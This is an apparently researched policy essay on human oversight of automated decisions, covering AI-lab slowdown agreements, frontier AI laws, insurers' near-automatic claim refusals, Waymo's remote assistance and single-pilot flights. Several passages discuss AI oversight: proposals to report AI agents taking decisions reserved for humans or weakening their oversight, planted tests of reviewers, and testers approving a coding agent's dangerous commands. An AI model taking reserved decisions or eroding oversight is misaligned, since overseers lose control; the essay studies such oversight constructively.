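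A company can call for a slowdown while speeding up without contradicting itself, if it believes that slowing alone would just give the lead to someone else. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That willingness would be enough for a joint slowdown in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow if the others do. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by continuing even if the others slow, so its willingness to accept penalties for continuing would be better evidence that it would slow than its promise.

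Verification would be difficult in either case. Anthropic notes that companies can hide a training run much more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a similar measure to shorten the time a rival can race in secret. METR's visit shows that such evaluators can publish a conclusion even when they can't publish the evidence. It also shows the limits of relying on a company's cooperation, since a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped midway through the assessment, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

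OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that each company could adopt separately. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while making its models much better at research.

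Companies that discuss such limits also face antitrust law, which generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

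Altman is right about controls that a company can keep even if its rivals don't. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to pause its own training or disconnect it from the internet. Amodei's request matters for controls that a company would keep only if its rivals did too, such as a long pause or a slow human review of every major experiment. The lawsuit may discourage those talks even if it fails, because lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other.

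Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance could clarify that companies may share safety research or methods for testing models. It would give less protection to an agreement to slow development, because private customers could still sue. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because companies would be complying with the law rather than coordinating with each other.

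### Disclosure and the duty to ask

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) outlines all three. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's audit requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
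| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These requirements cover disclosure and audits. They don't create a general duty to consult a person before an AI agent starts an experiment, changes another model's training or approves a release. A company could report each incident on time and pass its audit while leaving all of those decisions to AI.

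Disclosure can still help indirectly. If a company promises in its published framework that people will approve every release, an auditor can check whether they did. Rivals that want to keep consulting people gain some assurance that others are doing so. But the financial incentive to comply is small. In New York the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day.

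Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people. Their suggested list includes:

- starting a costly training run or scaling up an experiment
- using a model within the company or releasing it to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- delaying, pausing or resuming development on safety grounds
- retiring or replacing a model

They also propose planting flawed recommendations among the agents' proposals to see how often people reject them, and reporting any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans. The planted flaws would help distinguish real consultation from nominal approval. Airport security already uses fake weapons to check its screeners in the same way. Apollo runs similar tests on automatic monitors, so it might benefit if regulators adopted the idea, but that doesn't make the tests less useful.

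Reserving these decisions for humans should delay work much less than requiring approval for each action, because they come up far less often. Mistakes in them could also do the most harm to people outside the company. But Amdahl's law applies to them as well. A one-week review takes up about 4% of a six-month development cycle and a third of a three-week one. If AI shortens the cycle that much, a company that now considers the delay minor will have a strong reason to drop the review.

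A voluntary list could therefore disappear just when it matters most. Pistillo and colleagues ask for disclosure as a first step and do not propose making the whole list compulsory. A law could go further by requiring a named person to authorise the most consequential steps. All developers under that law would face the same delay as one another, as American brokers do under the market access rule, though the developers' delay would be far longer.

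Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials issue emergency orders to interrupt dangerous work, but companies would still choose when to consult people beforehand.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Neither that bill nor a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is law. In November Casar made the narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

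The narrower ban would have to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica raises. By Anthropic's figures, AI does large parts of more than 90% of the company's current research, so a ban on any AI contribution would outlaw most of that work. A ban on fully autonomous research would, by the same figures, outlaw nothing the company was doing in August. If lawmakers chose the second definition, companies could comply by keeping one person in the process, so the law would also need to specify what that person must decide. Developers in other countries could still leave humans out unless their governments joined an agreement such as the international compact Britain has proposed.

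## Health insurance: human review required by law

American health insurance shows what can happen when a law requires a person to take part in a decision but doesn't say what that person must do. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Insurers save money by making that review as short as possible, and lawsuits accuse two of the largest insurers of having doctors do little more than sign the refusals.

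### Why quick refusals save money

Before paying, an insurer checks that the patient's plan covers the treatment and that the treatment is "medically necessary", meaning that the patient's condition justifies it. It may do this before the treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or when the bill arrives. Software can approve a claim on its own. Traditionally, a nurse and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, handled refusals on medical grounds.

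Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that processing a refusal this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, paid for them. In 2010 it hired Alan Muney to find savings. His team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each diagnosis. When a bill didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal, and a medical director signed off the refusal in a batch with others. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

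In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. The old review process would have used up that saving.

The break-even rule assumed that mistakes cost the firm something, but a wrongful refusal usually saves an insurer money. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims of $300 each. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. If five patients appeal and win, the insurer pays $1,500 and keeps $28,500. To cancel that gain, a regulator would have to fine the insurer $5,700 for each successful appeal, 19 times the value of the claim. An insurer therefore has little financial reason to consult a doctor before refusing a doubtful claim, though it has good reason to consult one before paying it.

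Competition can strengthen this incentive, because customers can compare premiums far more easily than they can compare how carefully insurers decide to refuse claims. But an insurer with no rivals would also profit from quick refusals, so these cases don't prove that competition caused the quick refusals. They do show how a practice can spread between competitors, since Muney told ProPublica that his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna.

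### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

Internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna's dashboards at the time allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, according to a later ProPublica report. Some medical directors complained that this was too short to do the job well. At four minutes each, the PxDx refusals would have occupied about 60 doctors full time for those two months.

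In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient loses care, since the review happens after treatment. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The company's lawyers argue that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how and when Cigna uses the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

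Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors signed the refusals. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

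The ruling concerned what the plans and the law require, and the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. Where the judge considered both sides' evidence, it favoured Cigna. The judge found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

The case now continues with two plaintiffs. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors handled claims as the patients allege.

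### UnitedHealth: a prediction that may act as a limit

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and the family paid for nearly a year of further care until Lokken died. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the health insurance industry's practices, recounts the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

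Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient's records with those of about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to stop paying for nursing care.

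UnitedHealth Group denies this and describes its procedure in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs care.

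A prediction can shape the result even under that procedure. If nH Predict estimates 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, the tool has influenced when the doctor considers ending payment. Staff targets could increase that influence. According to Potter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. A coordinator held to that target could hardly extend one patient's stay much beyond the prediction without shortening another's.

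The complaint is also the source of the widely repeated figure that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of appealed refusals that patients won, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, and patients would win 18 of them. Those 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 9,980, especially since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

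A Senate investigation published in October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. However, naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) may help to separate the two. In March, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 on its policies for nursing facilities. The company must also disclose how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. The court did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

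*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class status and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate trial-ready date. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth waited too long to add a defence to the claim that the plaintiffs overpaid for their insurance. Potter notes that Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

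Most of the original claims against UnitedHealth failed because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer could avoid such a claim by deleting the promise, so patients need a duty that insurers can't remove by changing their contracts.

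### What American rules require

California law already allowed only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but it did not specify what the professional had to read first. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, an insurer's software must also use information specific to the patient and must not replace health professionals' decisions.

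Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances. Medicare's February 2024 guidance allows insurers to use algorithms, but they cannot end payment for nursing care based on a predicted length of stay alone, and someone must reassess the patient first.

| Rule | Must a person make or sign the refusal? | Must that person examine the individual case? | Can that person overturn the software? | Main enforcement |
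| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Yes, only the professional may decide | State inspections and penalties |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Federal audits and fines, patients' appeals |
| Texas, 2025 law | Yes, software may not make any part of a refusal | Not spelled out in this law | Yes | State audits |
| Arizona, since July 2026 | Yes, a medical director | Yes | Yes, using independent medical judgement | State insurance regulator |
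| Medicare's own AI trial | Yes, a licensed clinician | Yes, against Medicare's coverage rules | Yes | Medicare audits, adjustments to contractors' pay |

Other states chose weaker wording. Since January 2026, Nebraska has prohibited insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal. A doctor who glances at the algorithm's refusal and signs it might satisfy that rule, because the signature could count as a second basis. Maryland's 2025 law prohibits AI from replacing the health professional's role, which leaves regulators to decide how small that role can be.

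State laws also don't apply to every health plan. States generally cannot regulate plans that employers fund themselves. It also seems doubtful that nursing homes can use the California law to fight Medicare Advantage insurers over shortened stays, since federal law overrode most of the state-law claims in the UnitedHealth case. Clearpol's *SB 1120*, a page by a vendor that serves nursing homes, nevertheless presents the law as a way to do this.

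Where they do apply, these laws prevent insurers from legally competing for customers by eliminating the doctor's review. The Cigna judge observed that Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in exchange for letting something other than a health professional decide what is medically necessary. An insurer can still undercut its rivals by having its doctors review each case faster, which regulators will find harder to detect than a missing signature.

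Medicare began testing AI in its own prior authorisation in January 2026, through a six-state trial called WISeR. Traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval. In 2023 it handled fewer than 400,000 requests, according to Potter, while Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 50 million. The trial covers services that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, including some nerve implants and skin substitutes.

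Private technology companies review the requests, and only a licensed clinician can refuse one. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings, so the clinicians work for businesses that earn more when more requests are refused. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work, and a doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary. The pressure here comes from how Medicare pays its contractors, not from competition with another insurer to refuse claims quickly.

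### When a score is the decision

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

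Companies could try to evade the word "solely" in the same way as Nebraska's "sole basis". In December 2023 the European Union's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a company could avoid Article 22 by basing its decisions on a score calculated by another firm.

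Under this reasoning, the doctor's signature would matter less in nH Predict cases than how closely patients' stays follow the prediction. If a coordinator often departed from the estimate, that would be good evidence that a person was deciding, while a binding 1% target would be strong evidence that the tool determined the outcome. The judgment leaves national courts to decide how much reliance is too much, which a company can dispute for years.

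Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out requirements for human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

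The Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and public bodies' decisions about healthcare benefits, but it does not mention private insurers' decisions on individual claims. PxDx might also fall outside the Act because a fixed list of approved treatments may not count as AI. SB 1120 avoids that problem by covering algorithms and other software tools as well as AI.

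### Are states competing to require less?

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also presented the wider package as a way to make European business more competitive.

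The delay is weak evidence of a race between governments, because missing standards would have been a problem even without foreign rivals. Another proposal in the same package is stronger evidence, because it would directly reduce the number of decisions in which the law requires human involvement. It would let companies use Article 22's contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

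Britain has already gone further. It kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to automate significant decisions much more widely. They must tell people about each decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The government presented the Act as a source of economic growth, so it probably loosened the rules partly to attract business.

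The Act gives the critics only limited support. It largely keeps the older restrictions for health data, so health insurers gain little freedom from it. It also treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, which makes a signature alone a weaker defence. Britain also has a reason not to loosen its rules too far, because it values access to the larger EU market, and the EU lets personal data flow to Britain only while it considers British protection essentially equivalent to its own.

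The larger change is that, under the new British rule, most people can ask for human intervention only after the decision, when it is too late for consultation. American experience suggests that few will ask. Customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million insurance denials in 2021, according to PBS News Hour. Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. Insurers thus reversed roughly 300,000 denials, while about 2.8 million stood because nobody appealed.

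American states have been adding requirements that health insurers consult humans. States can do this without losing insurers to other states, because a company that sells policies to Californians must follow California's rules wherever its computers are. Governments that hope to attract AI developers are more likely to lose them over strict rules, since a developer can move and still sell to the same customers.

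### When the human is part of the problem

Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, argues that laws like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the software, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects to all of them because research gives little reason to think people can provide the oversight required. People defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often can't tell the two apart.

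Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about its algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that employee takes the blame instead of the managers who chose the system or the company that sold it. Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

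Green wrote about governments, but the argument also fits Cigna's defence that doctors had signed the refusals, and the experiment in which paid testers approved most of a coding agent's dangerous commands, quite well. Neither case justifies abandoning human review, though. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a patient's file is doing a different job from one who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds, and a regulator can tell them apart if it collects the right evidence.

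Regulators could most easily start by checking time per case, because insurers already record it. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A regulator with those scorecards in 2022 could have spotted one doctor's 121,000 refusals in two months. Requiring a minimum time would be less reliable, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. It would also make many small refusals unprofitable again, so insurers would probably go back to paying for cheap tests without review. Patients would receive fewer unexpected bills, but premiums would have to cover some unnecessary tests.

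A doctor also needs the authority to overrule the software. The laws in California and Arizona grant it, but an insurer can undermine it by setting speed targets or disciplining staff who depart from the software's predictions. Regulators should therefore examine how insurers pay and assess their reviewers, as the Minnesota court is allowing the plaintiffs to do.

Publishing reversal rates would help if insurers reported both how often their doctors reject the software's recommendation and how often patients win appeals. Appeals alone produce figures like the disputed 90%. Having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, would give a better measure. A sample of 400 would normally estimate an insurer's error rate to within about five percentage points.

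A low reversal rate could still mean either that the software is good or that the doctors aren't checking its decisions. Planted tests, which Pistillo and colleagues proposed for AI companies, could show which. A regulator would insert fictitious claims that the software marks for refusal but that any doctor who read the file would approve. A doctor who signed refusals without reading the files would fail nearly all of these tests. If each of naviHealth's 122 doctors received 20 such cases a year and spent ten minutes on each, the tests would take about 400 hours in total, roughly a fifth of one doctor's working year.

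## Driverless taxis and airline cockpits: licences and liability

A health insurer's mistakes mostly stay hidden because few patients appeal. When a driverless taxi blocks a street or hits someone, there are usually witnesses, and the owner can lose its permit or face a jury. Transport is therefore a good place to look for outside pressure that keeps people involved in automated decisions.

### How a Waymo asks for advice

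Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. The software on board each car steers and brakes, and it contacts a remote worker when it meets something ambiguous, but nobody drives the car remotely. Waymo, the driverless truck maker Aurora (2026) and five other companies described such arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey.

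According to Waymo's letter, a request goes to any free agent with the right certification. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and is then free to take another request. The car keeps control throughout, checks each suggestion against its current sensor data, and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the agent's proposed path.

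The car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests itself before anyone answers. Those requests are not really consultation, because the car doesn't wait for a reply. In other cases it does wait, which is selective consultation in everyday commercial use.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most recent staffing figures. In February, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so Waymo was paying for less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, or about 90 cents even at $30 an hour. A rival that abolished its remote staff would gain very little on price. Stricter staffing rules can make remote staff much more expensive. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to HumanProgress, though it has since loosened the rule. Under the original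 rule, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 agents on duty.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their cars request help from remote staff. Waymo told the senator that the figure would help its competitors. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses California's data to count 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which remote staff helped a car. That is about four per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The count excludes requests that didn't involve a stop.

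Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially over time, as the hopeful view of delegation predicts, but the rate of assisted stops was flat between the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and stops may not change in step with requests.

Agents also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the information but didn't.

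### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply.

Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing with California's transport regulator. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

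Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car was recorded as needing outside help. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* covers this category of stop. Waymo notes some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In a filing published by SFMTA, San Francisco's agencies say their records can't give a complete picture of the effect on emergency crews.

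A small shortage of staff can cause a long delay when all the cars request help at once. Suppose the agents can answer 140 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach a person. On a normal day the same agents would have time to spare, because cars in different places run into difficulty at different times.

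Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said regulators should now demand proof that companies can cope with an earthquake.

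Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request human confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young. Waymo began sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals surge.

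This was probably a sensible change, and a monopolist would have had the same reasons to make it. Consulting humans had become burdensome, and much of the burden fell on other road users and emergency crews. But the cars now make more decisions in unusual conditions without consulting a person. Confident errors are more likely in those conditions, and no one gets a chance to correct them.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty, but Waymo will probably employ fewer because it expects its cars to need less help per mile.

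Since July 2026, California law has generally required companies operating cars with nobody inside to maintain a telephone line for emergency officials, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Each car also needs a device that lets nearby officials talk to a remote human operator. These rules let firefighters reach a person, but they don't require the car to consult one.

### Did the market reward caution?

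In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that safety helps companies commercially. They compare four companies, find that market success was "strongly correlated with safety", and think the link is causal.

| Company | Safety record | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles | About 4,000 cars, with plans for 20,000 |
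| Cruise | One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 | Closed, after General Motors stopped funding its taxi service |
| Uber | One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars |
| Tesla | Lawsuits over its driver-assistance system, with too few driverless miles to judge its taxis | Expanding a small driverless taxi service |

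Cruise fits the claim best. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misread the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It would not have dragged her if it had stayed still until a person decided what to do.

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on the taxi service in December 2024. So Cruise failed after an accident rather than for lack of early money, and a regulator, not its passengers, punished it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as "small but helpful", but in this case it looks decisive, and they acknowledge that the lost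 licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

Cruise's technology may also have been weaker. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. That figure isn't comparable with the one for Waymo's assisted stops, which uses a narrower measure and comes from three years later. Still, a company whose cars need help that often will struggle to make money, even if they never injure anyone.

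The link is weaker for Uber. Its test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to supervise the car, was streaming a television show. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and noted that the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months before the crash. Yet about a year after the death, Toyota, SoftBank and another investor agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit. Uber sold it to Aurora in December 2020, when the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business and the unit was still losing a lot of money.

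Tesla is the awkward case because it has been aggressive and is still growing. Compton (2026) reports the company's July claim in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. By 3 September the total had passed one million miles, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. In February, Waymo was driving that far in under two days, and TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Waymo's lead at 200 million miles.

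Tesla's taxis have driven too few miles to show that they are safe. Even with no "notable" incidents in 380,000 miles, the true rate could be as high as one every 127,000 miles, and Tesla chose what counted as "notable". The evidence against the taxis is also weak. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds that crashes have risen faster than miles, but Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla and the numbers are small.

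*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls Tesla's attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, Tesla is behind because of an engineering choice and not because customers punished it for recklessness.

Money and technology could explain much of the correlation. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and this autumn it borrowed another $5 billion. A company with rich backers can test for years before it needs revenue. Better software prevents crashes and reduces the need for remote staff. A poorer company with the same attitude to safety might have been just as careful and gone bankrupt. Four companies are too few to separate the effects of money, technology and attitude to safety.

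Waymo's experience in 2026 suggests that a company with a strong position can hold back without lasting harm to its business. It halted freeway driving for more than two months, and Hubbard finds that its weekly California rides averaged about 9% lower in July and August than in June. They reached a record in September. A smaller competitor might not have recovered so easily.

### The second pilot

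Airlines have strong reasons to cut their crews, but so far regulators haven't let them. On a long flight, the autopilot does most of the flying while two pilots supervise it and check each other. Very long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that everyone can rest. A proposal called extended minimum-crew operations would reduce the crew on these flights to two pilots, with one sleeping during the cruise while the other sat alone at the controls.

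Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation both sought approval for flights with a single pilot at the controls, and the airline Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on the idea. In 2022 more than 40 countries asked the United Nations' aviation agency to help make such flights safe. Pilots' unions in Europe and North America campaigned against the idea. The unions have jobs to protect, but their members would also be the ones alone in the cockpit.

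The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, of whether flights with one pilot at the controls while the other rests could be as safe as flights with two at the controls. The study, published in June 2025, concluded that this could not be adequately demonstrated with current cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off without anyone noticing, and nobody would catch the pilot's errors. Toilet breaks are also a problem, and a colleague woken in an emergency may need many minutes to think clearly.

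A Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024 illustrates the danger of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. The captain stepped out for a few minutes, and the co-pilot lost consciousness. The autopilot kept the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flying steadily for about ten minutes with no conscious pilot at the controls. The captain could not get in with the normal door code and had to use an emergency one. The co-pilot recovered enough to open the door.

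EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology that would help two pilots, and has not approved the proposal. European and American rules still require at least two pilots on large passenger jets.

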